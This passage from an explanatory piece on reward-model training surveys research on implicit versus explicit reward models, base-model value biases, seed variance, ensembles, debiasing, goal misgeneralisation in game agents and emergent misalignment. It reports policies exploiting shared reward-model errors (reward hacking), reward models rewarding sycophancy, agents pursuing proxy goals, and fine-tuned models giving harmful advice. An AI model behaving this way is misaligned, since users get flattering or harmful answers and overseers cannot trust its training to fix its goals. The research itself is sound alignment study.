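For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons of general chat responses and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. When the researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, 39 had kept their meaning. These are the average accuracies:

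| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
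| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Mathematics, RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Explicit models did better than implicit models on every version of the chat test. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording, but the chat results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The explicit models led by 10.6 points on the original test and 10.8 on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing hurt both kinds about equally. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores more, by 10.7 points against 3.0. Razin and colleagues reply in effect that the original test is itself a change of wording, because new responses use different words from the training responses even when their meaning is similar.

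The mathematics results support the paper's argument better. After training on one mathematics dataset, both kinds of model scored about 97 per cent on new examples from it. On another mathematics dataset, the explicit models still scored 98.8 per cent, while the implicit ones scored close to chance. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, but the 47-point gap is still strong evidence because the models had scored about the same on the first dataset.

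On new subjects, however, the implicit models did better on average. After chat training, they averaged 72.0 per cent on mathematics and code, compared with 62.1 for the explicit models. After mathematics training, the implicit models averaged 51.7 per cent on new subjects and the explicit ones 50.5, a small lead that came from code. Both kinds scored below 50 per cent on all four versions of the chat test, too low to be useful, though explicit models won more often on the paraphrased and Spanish versions. Razin and colleagues can't explain the implicit models' advantage on code and on one of the mathematics sets, and they say that other factors probably affect how each kind generalises. The explicit formula therefore can't be assumed to be safer when a model will face new topics rather than new wording.

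They also tested two simpler explanations on the largest of the six models. An implicit reward depends on the representations at every token, not just the last, and it subtracts the reference model's log probability. Explicit models that averaged the representations of all tokens and implicit models with no reference model showed the same pattern as before.

Implicit models also trailed explicit ones on *RMGAP* (May 2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. An implicit model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 55.4, compared with 64.7 for an explicit model built on the same base and 70.0 for the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The training data differed, so the formula may account for only part of the gap.

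### Is judging easier than generating?

A rival explanation is that the implicit reward model may have a harder task to learn. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, and an explicit reward model only has to judge responses. Training an implicit model to score good responses highly also makes it more likely to write them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, develop this idea to explain why training a reward model and then a policy often works better than DPO. They prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express matching sets of functions and training finds the exact optimum. But when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the two-stage method did clearly better, even with the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser.

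The proposed explanation relies on inductive bias. Suppose a simple rule is enough to judge summaries, and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. The first stage then learns a simple reward from a limited number of comparisons, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Each reward corresponds to a policy, but computing the policy from the reward can take a lot of computation, and DPO has to learn that policy directly from the comparisons.

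Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the advantage of judging over writing. In one test, the summaries had only two words, so writing one was hardly more complicated than judging it. The second stage improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other test, the reward counted how many words of a summary appeared in the same order in a human-written one. Judging a summary this way requires the human-written one, and a model with access to that could copy it. The second stage brought no improvement in this test.

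The second of these results also fits the shared-words explanation, because a reward that counts particular words should suit a model that relies on particular words. The two-word summaries are harder to explain this way unless the test summaries mostly reused words from training, because the one-token theorem predicts failure even on the shortest responses.

### Finding a cycle and checking one

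Razin and colleagues tested the rival explanation on a task where judging an answer is much easier than generating one. The task involved Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but no known method quickly finds a Hamiltonian cycle in every large network that has one.

They made 1,000 training and 200 test networks with ten points each. Each comparison paired a Hamiltonian cycle with an ordering of the same points that did not form a Hamiltonian cycle. They trained both kinds of reward model from a language model with 1 billion parameters, then prompted the implicit ones to write a cycle for every network.

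| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit models judged responses slightly better than the explicit ones, although they could not produce a single cycle. If the explanation from shared words is right, implicit models should have no disadvantage here, because every response consists of the same ten numbers and the test contains no unfamiliar words.

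A short proof shows that a model can judge responses perfectly and still almost never generate a correct one. Suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(δ/β), and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new model scores every correct response exactly δ above every incorrect one. But if the reference model produced a correct response once in a trillion attempts and the factor is 1,000, the new model produces one only about once in a billion.

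The factor can be much larger. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which a lead of 0.07 corresponds to a factor of about 1,100 and a lead of 1 to a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. If an implicit model gave every correct response a lead of 1 over every incorrect one, it would nearly always generate correct responses, unless the reference model's chance of doing so was extremely small. Ranking pairs correctly requires much less. A cycle only has to gain more probability, or lose less, than the wrong ordering it is paired with, and both can remain far less likely than some other wrong text that never appears in a comparison.

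The test therefore shows that implicit models don't necessarily get worse at ranking the pairs people are likely to compare when answers are much harder to generate than to judge. It covers only one artificial task, and on natural language the extra complexity of a good policy could still make implicit models need more data. Swamy and colleagues found that implicit models were less accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, but those summaries also varied in wording, so either the wording or the policy's extra complexity could explain the result.

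Their explanation for the better policies is also still possible. A policy has to generate good responses, which a reward model can rank well without being able to generate. Razin and colleagues accept that this gap may explain why two-stage training often beats DPO, and suggest reliance on particular words as another possible cause. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare trained policies on tasks that vary the wording and the difficulty of generation independently. The advantage of two-stage training also varies between studies, and in one DPO did better. When Rafailov and colleagues had policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a policy trained in two stages.

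## The same preference data on different base models

The learned reward depends on the scoring formula, but it also changes with the base model, even when the formula, the comparisons and the training settings stay the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, give relatively high scores to words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma give relatively high scores to words such as "love" and "friends".

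### Scoring every one-word answer

In exhaustive token search, the researchers pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Because this tests every one-token answer, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Different reward models score on different scales, so the researchers compare the tokens' ranks.

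To relate the ranks to values, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested. It lists words for agency (a person's own goals and abilities) and communion (relationships with others). For each reward model, the researchers took the median rank of each group of words.

They tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests the models weren't merely giving high scores to familiar words, since they would then have done so for both questions. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves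 are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

The difference also appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most to a language model trained to score well:

| Base model | Communion words in the top ten | Agency words in the top ten | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 | Love, Compassion, Harmony |
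| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 | Freedom, Opportunity |

Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words at the top, so their preference for agency is only relative to Gemma.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on the first question also did so on the second, so those differences may have little to do with what the models score as good or bad.

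Comparing the ten public models cannot isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differed in size and their developers used different data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues next compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, give to agency and communion words as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern, which was already present in the pretrained versions, before any training to follow instructions.

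To search the whole vocabulary for differences, they used a version of the implicit reward, with Gemma as the reference model. The plain log ratio is misleading here because it gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8 but the score is only 0.000007. If a word's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the log ratio is 1.8 and the score is 0.63. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and they identified all ten using this score.

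In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50, and "Love" had −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

It is less clear how the difference gets into the reward, because an explicit reward model does not use the token probabilities. Differences in the representations alone could be enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in both base models, the representations of preferred and rejected responses differ by (1, 0), so training gives both reward models weights in that direction. If one base model represents "freedom" as (0.6, 0.8) and "love" as (0.4, 0.9), and the other swaps these vectors, the reward models agree on every training comparison but rank the two words in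 opposite orders. Christian and colleagues leave the real mechanism to future work.

### Training on identical comparisons

To isolate the effect of the base model, they trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. For training data, they used Skywork, which has about 77,000 comparisons, and sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons drawn from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

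On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then levelled off, although training ran for more than 9,500 steps. Training on the comparisons brought the models' scores closer together. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". One likely reason the narrowing stopped is that training steps shrink as a model learns to rank its comparisons correctly, so differences that don't increase the training loss can remain.

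The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. In these experiments, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. That number does not apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between it and the other models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it still differed from the Llama model after 106,000 comparisons. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, which might need more or less data.

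Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two public reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, whose developers had used more than 630,000 comparisons. The developers had also kept the language model's original output layer and added a term to the training loss that keeps the representations useful for generating text. This term may preserve the base model's bias, because it discourages changes to the representations. The amount of data and the training method both differed from the controlled experiments, so the comparison cannot show whether the gap remained because of the extra term or because even a dataset this large cannot overcome the base model. Finding out would require training on the same 630,000 comparisons with and without the term.

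The base model's effect extends beyond single words. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests three reward models that share a training pipeline but have different base models. In one test, the user suggests an answer to a question, and the researchers record how often the reward model gives that answer the highest score. In another, they add "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and check whether the reward model favours high confidence when the answer is right.

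| Base model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |

Of the two larger models, the one based on Qwen deferred less to users' mistakes, and the one based on Llama matched its confidence to correctness better. For agreement, each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly without a suggestion, so the questions differed somewhat between models.

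Unlike these tests, the question about the greatest thing ever has no right answer. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with each other and did not measure what people would answer. The gap between two models could therefore narrow while both are still far from what people prefer.

### Different random seeds

Reward models trained on the same data and from the same base model can still differ, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. A number called the seed determines these choices.

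In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they looked interchangeable.

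The reward models diverged when the researchers used them to choose outputs or train a policy. Given 16 candidate summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Each also scored its own picks much higher than models from other pretraining runs did. When the researchers trained a policy against one reward model, the reward models increasingly disagreed about the policy's outputs.

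*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) later found the same kind of variation in newer models. Ten reward models were trained on the same data, and their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4 (a standard deviation of about 2). This is a large spread, since a gap of 2 between two responses' scores predicts an 88 per cent chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The gaps between responses also varied substantially across models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset, which would be harmless.

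*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a spread of about 0.011 in overall benchmark scores across five seeds, but 0.072 on a subset called Ties, where questions have several acceptable answers. With the seed fixed, the spread on Ties fell to 0.008, so random choices in training caused most of the variation.

Small errors matter more once a policy is optimised. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 1 point. In the best policy under the usual penalty of strength λ for departing from the base model, this error multiplies the response's probability relative to correctly scored ones by e^(1/λ). The factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. An error on a rare kind of response hardly affects accuracy on test data, but optimisation can make that kind of response common. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the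 exact loss of true reward that results and show that it depends on this exponential factor.

### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an average of their scores should be harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by having reward models pick the best of many summaries. They then counted how often a larger reward model scored the pick above a summary from the original policy:

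| Reward used for picking | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds helped most because those models differed most. But averaging did not remove errors that all five reward models rewarded. Policies trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of their answers, although only 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

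Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much shared errors limit averaging. If J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

As a share of one model's variance, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Average of 5 | Average of 100 |
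|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.901 |

When reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 of them is only slightly more precise than averaging 5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, an average of four was only as precise as about 1.5 independent ones.

Engineers sometimes treat disagreement between reward models as a warning that the scores are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models each score an answer 5. The answer may really be worth 5, or it may be worth 3 and all three models overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

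Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result about policies, treating each reward model as an independent draw from the same training process. As n grows, a policy trained on the average of n reward models approaches the true reward earned by a policy trained on the mean of all the rewards the process could produce, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging over seeds therefore removes the random part of the choice rule but leaves the systematic part, including whatever the shared base model contributes.

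In practice, averaging is still worth doing. Afrin and Shihab had every combination of five reward models pick from 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The average of all five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did, and it overestimated the quality of its picks much less. More elaborate ways to combine the scores were not reliably better than the plain average. The test is limited because the solutions came from a small language model that was rarely right.

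Averaging over different base models would reduce some of the systematic error, but it would not show which model is right. An average of a Llama model and a Gemma model would place "love" and "freedom" between the two models' rankings, and the preference data gives no reason to think this compromise is more accurate than either ranking. Afrin and Shihab could not test whether mixing families reduces errors more than mixing models within one family, because both pairs in their multi-family test came from the same family.

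### Removing a preference for length

Engineers can also remove a bias directly if they know what it is. The best-known case is a preference for long answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict which of two responses is longer from the reward model's representations of them. They add a penalty to the reward model's loss that grows as these predictions improve, so training reduces the information about length in the representations.

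With ordinary training, the correlation between reward and length on a benchmark was 0.533. The new method lowered it to 0.468, the lowest of the methods Li and colleagues compared but still substantial. The ideal correlation may not be zero, since longer answers are sometimes better. The preference for length doesn't seem to have come simply from the training data, where rejected texts averaged 707 tokens and preferred ones 623. Li and colleagues attribute it to the standard training objective. The base model is another possible source, but their experiments don't test this because all their reward models started from the same one.

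Fein and colleagues measured length bias with correctness held fixed. For each mathematics question, they paired a wrong answer with a short correct answer of about 171 words, and separately with a long correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both pairings. An older model did so much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected data to discourage wordiness, did so less often when the correct answer was long, so the correction had produced the opposite bias.

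Their own remedy works on a finished reward model. They average the representations of the long answers and of the short ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every representation h before computing the reward:

new h = h − (p·h)·p

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p·h = 2 and the new representation is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. On new questions with 64 candidate answers each, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

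The same remedy failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. It could not reduce the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as reducing the reward for agreeing with right ones.

### What remains after the named biases are gone

Suppose each of the sorting robot's training items is either red, round and heavy or none of these. If the three features have the same units, the smallest weights that fit are ⅓ for each. If the designer decides that colour should not count and fixes its weight at zero, the smallest weights that fit become ½ for shape and ½ for heaviness. The robot no longer rewards colour, but shape now counts for more, and the designer still can't tell from the data whether it should count at all. A reward model with 4,096 features can have many more such correlations, and removing one direction still leaves 4,095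 others.

Removing several biases together can also weaken each correction. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, usually the preferred ones, and then tested the reward models on pairs where only the worse response contained it:

| Biases the method targets | Accuracy, phrase in 40% of training responses | Accuracy, phrase in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 79.7% |
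| Sycophancy | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Sycophancy and length | 84.4% | 85.1% |

Adding the correction for length removed most of the gain when the phrase appeared in 40 per cent of responses, but little of it when the phrase appeared in 80 per cent. Overall accuracy on a separate benchmark was highest when the method targeted both biases, so the trade-off may still be worthwhile.

Most methods of this kind need a list of biases in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, handles five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs. Such lists have so far been incomplete. Fein and colleagues found two biases that researchers had not described in reward models: a preference for answers in certain positions, and a tendency to reward or penalise the writing style of particular language models.

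Programs can now search for biases that nobody has named. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such patterns made three reward models more resistant to bias. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features that predict which response people chose. It rediscovered several known biases, but in one part of the data none of its 95 candidate features passed testing. The method could not distinguish between an absence of bias there and a bias that its features could not describe. A search of the preference data alone would also miss a bias that comes from the base model.

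Even a complete list would not settle the choice between the remaining rewards. Most people agree that a correct answer should not lose because it is long, so Fein and colleagues had a standard to correct towards. People do not agree in this way about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever. Treating either answer as a bias requires a view about what people want, and if the comparisons fit every possible view, no rule for choosing between rewards can be right for all of them. Engineers could collect comparisons between answers that stress achievement and answers that stress relationships. These would give the reward model evidence on the question and show how much people disagree about it.

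## Agents and language models trained where two goals fit equally well

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when engineers write down the correct reward and train the agent on it directly. If a second reward would have given the same values in every training situation, the trained agent may act on that one instead. Researchers cannot read the goal from the agent's network, so they infer it from what the agent does in situations where the two rewards differ. Saying that the agent pursues a goal then means only that the goal predicts its behaviour. Inferring a goal this way is as ambiguous as inferring a person's reward from demonstrations.

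### A coin that was always at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, so a reward for reaching the end would have been indistinguishable from the reward for reaching the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

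Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Sometimes an agent touched the coin only because it lay in the way, so they also worked out how often an agent would have missed an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often, which suggests that it had some effect on their behaviour.

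When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. Agents trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

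Another of their games shows that the two goals need not match perfectly. Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. One possible reason is that keys gave the agents something to aim for more often than chests did.

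### Which goal does the behaviour show?

The goal "reach the end of the level" is itself ambiguous. In CoinRun the coin lay beside a wall, so an agent that ran to the end might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the agent reached the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor behaved as if the goal were to move right, but the critic's estimates fitted a goal of being at the wall, so someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

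Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent pursues one of a list of goals and one in which a "device" follows a fixed table of responses to what is in front of it. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward and the goal-directed explanation makes its path more probable than the device does. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led to where the goal used to be, the goal-directed explanation made it about 8 million times as probable as the device did. When the path was mostly random, the device explained it better.

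The test was easy here because every possible goal was a single square. In a larger environment, the answer would depend on which goals the researchers listed and how likely they considered each one beforehand. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing such a list is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

### Colour, shape and the red channel

In a second maze experiment, where position did not indicate the goal, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then placed it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned colour rather than shape, as a learner might settle on redness in the red-and-round example.

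In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a simpler reason to doubt this reading. The agent saw a shrunken version of the picture, in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so in many runs the agent could see only one of the two objects.

They built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. In most set-ups they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, then tested each on the same 1,000 levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80 per cent of levels as a full preference for it.

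The first result matched the original one, with most agents choosing the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The explanation lies in how the agents receive colours. A picture reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, this is what an agent that used only one of them would see:

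| Objects in the test | Agent using the red channel | Agent using the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

According to the table, an agent that chooses a green line over a red one should also choose the gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this pattern among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The agents' choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose the gem. They divided roughly evenly between the red line and the green line, and many had no strong preference. The apparent general preference for colour was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, and training again with a new seed could reverse it.

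The channels do not explain all of the agents' preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a hundred agents to find a red line, which the agents could detect only through the red channel, so they expected the agents to share a preference. When the agents were given a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers do not know why. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

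The random seed had a similar effect on reward models, but in the maze experiment it determined both the training mazes and the initial weights, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Either way, a result from one trained agent is weak evidence of what the same procedure would produce the next time.

### Choosing training levels by regret

The 2 per cent result suggests training on levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour as a remedy, but a designer who has not thought of the second goal doesn't know which levels those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find them automatically.

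Suppose 99 of every 100 training levels have the cheese in the corner, and finding the cheese earns a reward of 1. Compare an agent that always goes to the corner with a clumsier one that finds the cheese 95 per cent of the time wherever it is:

| | Average reward in training | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
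| Finds the cheese 95 per cent of the time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Regret here is the most reward an agent could have earned in a level minus the reward it did earn. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it favours the agent that goes to the corner. Minimax regret training, which minimises an agent's highest regret on any level, favours the other agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both halves. Suppose rewards are scaled so that a run's total lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two goals, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere, because being wrong in those levels lowers its average reward by at most ε. In contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible has an average regret of at most ε on any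 mixture of levels. This is because a policy that can observe which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in its worst level, and its average over levels cannot exceed that.

In practice, a second program picks the training levels in which the agent's regret seems highest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program picks more of those levels until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

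The tests used three games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. With ordinary training, agents needed these levels to make up about 1 in 10 of the training levels in two games and about 1 in 100 in the third. In one of the two games that needed 1 in 10, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 in 100. The most advanced combination was robust in all three games, even at 1 in 100,000.

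That combination had an unrealistic advantage because a program supplied the value of the highest possible reward in each level. Without this information, the methods estimated that value as the highest reward any earlier attempt had earned. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimate was too low there and the regret looked small. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also generally failed when the starting set contained no distinguishing levels, unless the program could create them by editing other levels.

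All of this assumes that the designer can generate the unusual levels and that the reward is correct in them. If the reward is learned from people, their data may fit several rewards equally well, and those rewards may differ in exactly these levels. A regret-based method would then strongly train the agent to pursue whichever reward the learner happened to pick.

### Training predictors to disagree

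When the correct answer in unusual cases is unknown, a learner can keep several explanations and ask a person to choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces such a method for classifying images and text. In its running example, every photographed cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could rely on either the animal or the background, and one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

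The method gives a single network several outputs, called heads, which each make their own prediction. Training aims to make every head fit the labelled photographs and to make the heads' predictions on a separate set of unlabelled photographs statistically independent. The unlabelled set must include combinations missing from the labelled set, such as cows on sand.

Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could reverse another head's answers on the new photographs while using the same feature. If the new photographs contain the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, a head that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background agree on half of them. Neither prediction reveals anything about the other, so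 the mutual information is zero. For a head and its exact opposite it is log 2, or 0.69, the highest possible value for two evenly split yes-or-no predictions.

The program then picks the photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few, and the head with the most correct answers wins. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, altered so that every water bird in the training set appeared over water and every land bird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

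| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 34.8% |
| Two ordinary networks, a person's labels decide | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to disagree, a person's labels decide | 82.4% |

The person's labels barely helped in choosing between two ordinary networks, because both relied on the background. The labels are useful only if training has already produced a candidate that uses the right feature. When such candidates were available, choosing among them with four labels worked better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

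The method has a weakness when the features remain correlated in the unlabelled photographs. If most cows there still stand on grass, a head that correctly identifies the animal and one that correctly identifies the background would not be independent, so training would push at least one of them away from its feature. The results were also weaker on photographs of faces, where the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the answer. The method reached 55.0 per cent on the worst group, while a rival reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with labels for each group and 40.6 per cent without them.

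Lee and colleagues did not test agents, for which a single choice can affect everything that follows. But *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that likewise learned from new situations without being told the answer. It continued to learn without reward in levels where the coin had moved, and its designers report that it generalised to the right goal.

### Bad medical advice and bad advice in general

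Language models offer a stranger example of a tie. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and later researchers also produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models were trained by fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns to imitate a few thousand example answers. The examples take the place of a reward, and "misaligned" describes only the model's answers, which another language model usually scores.

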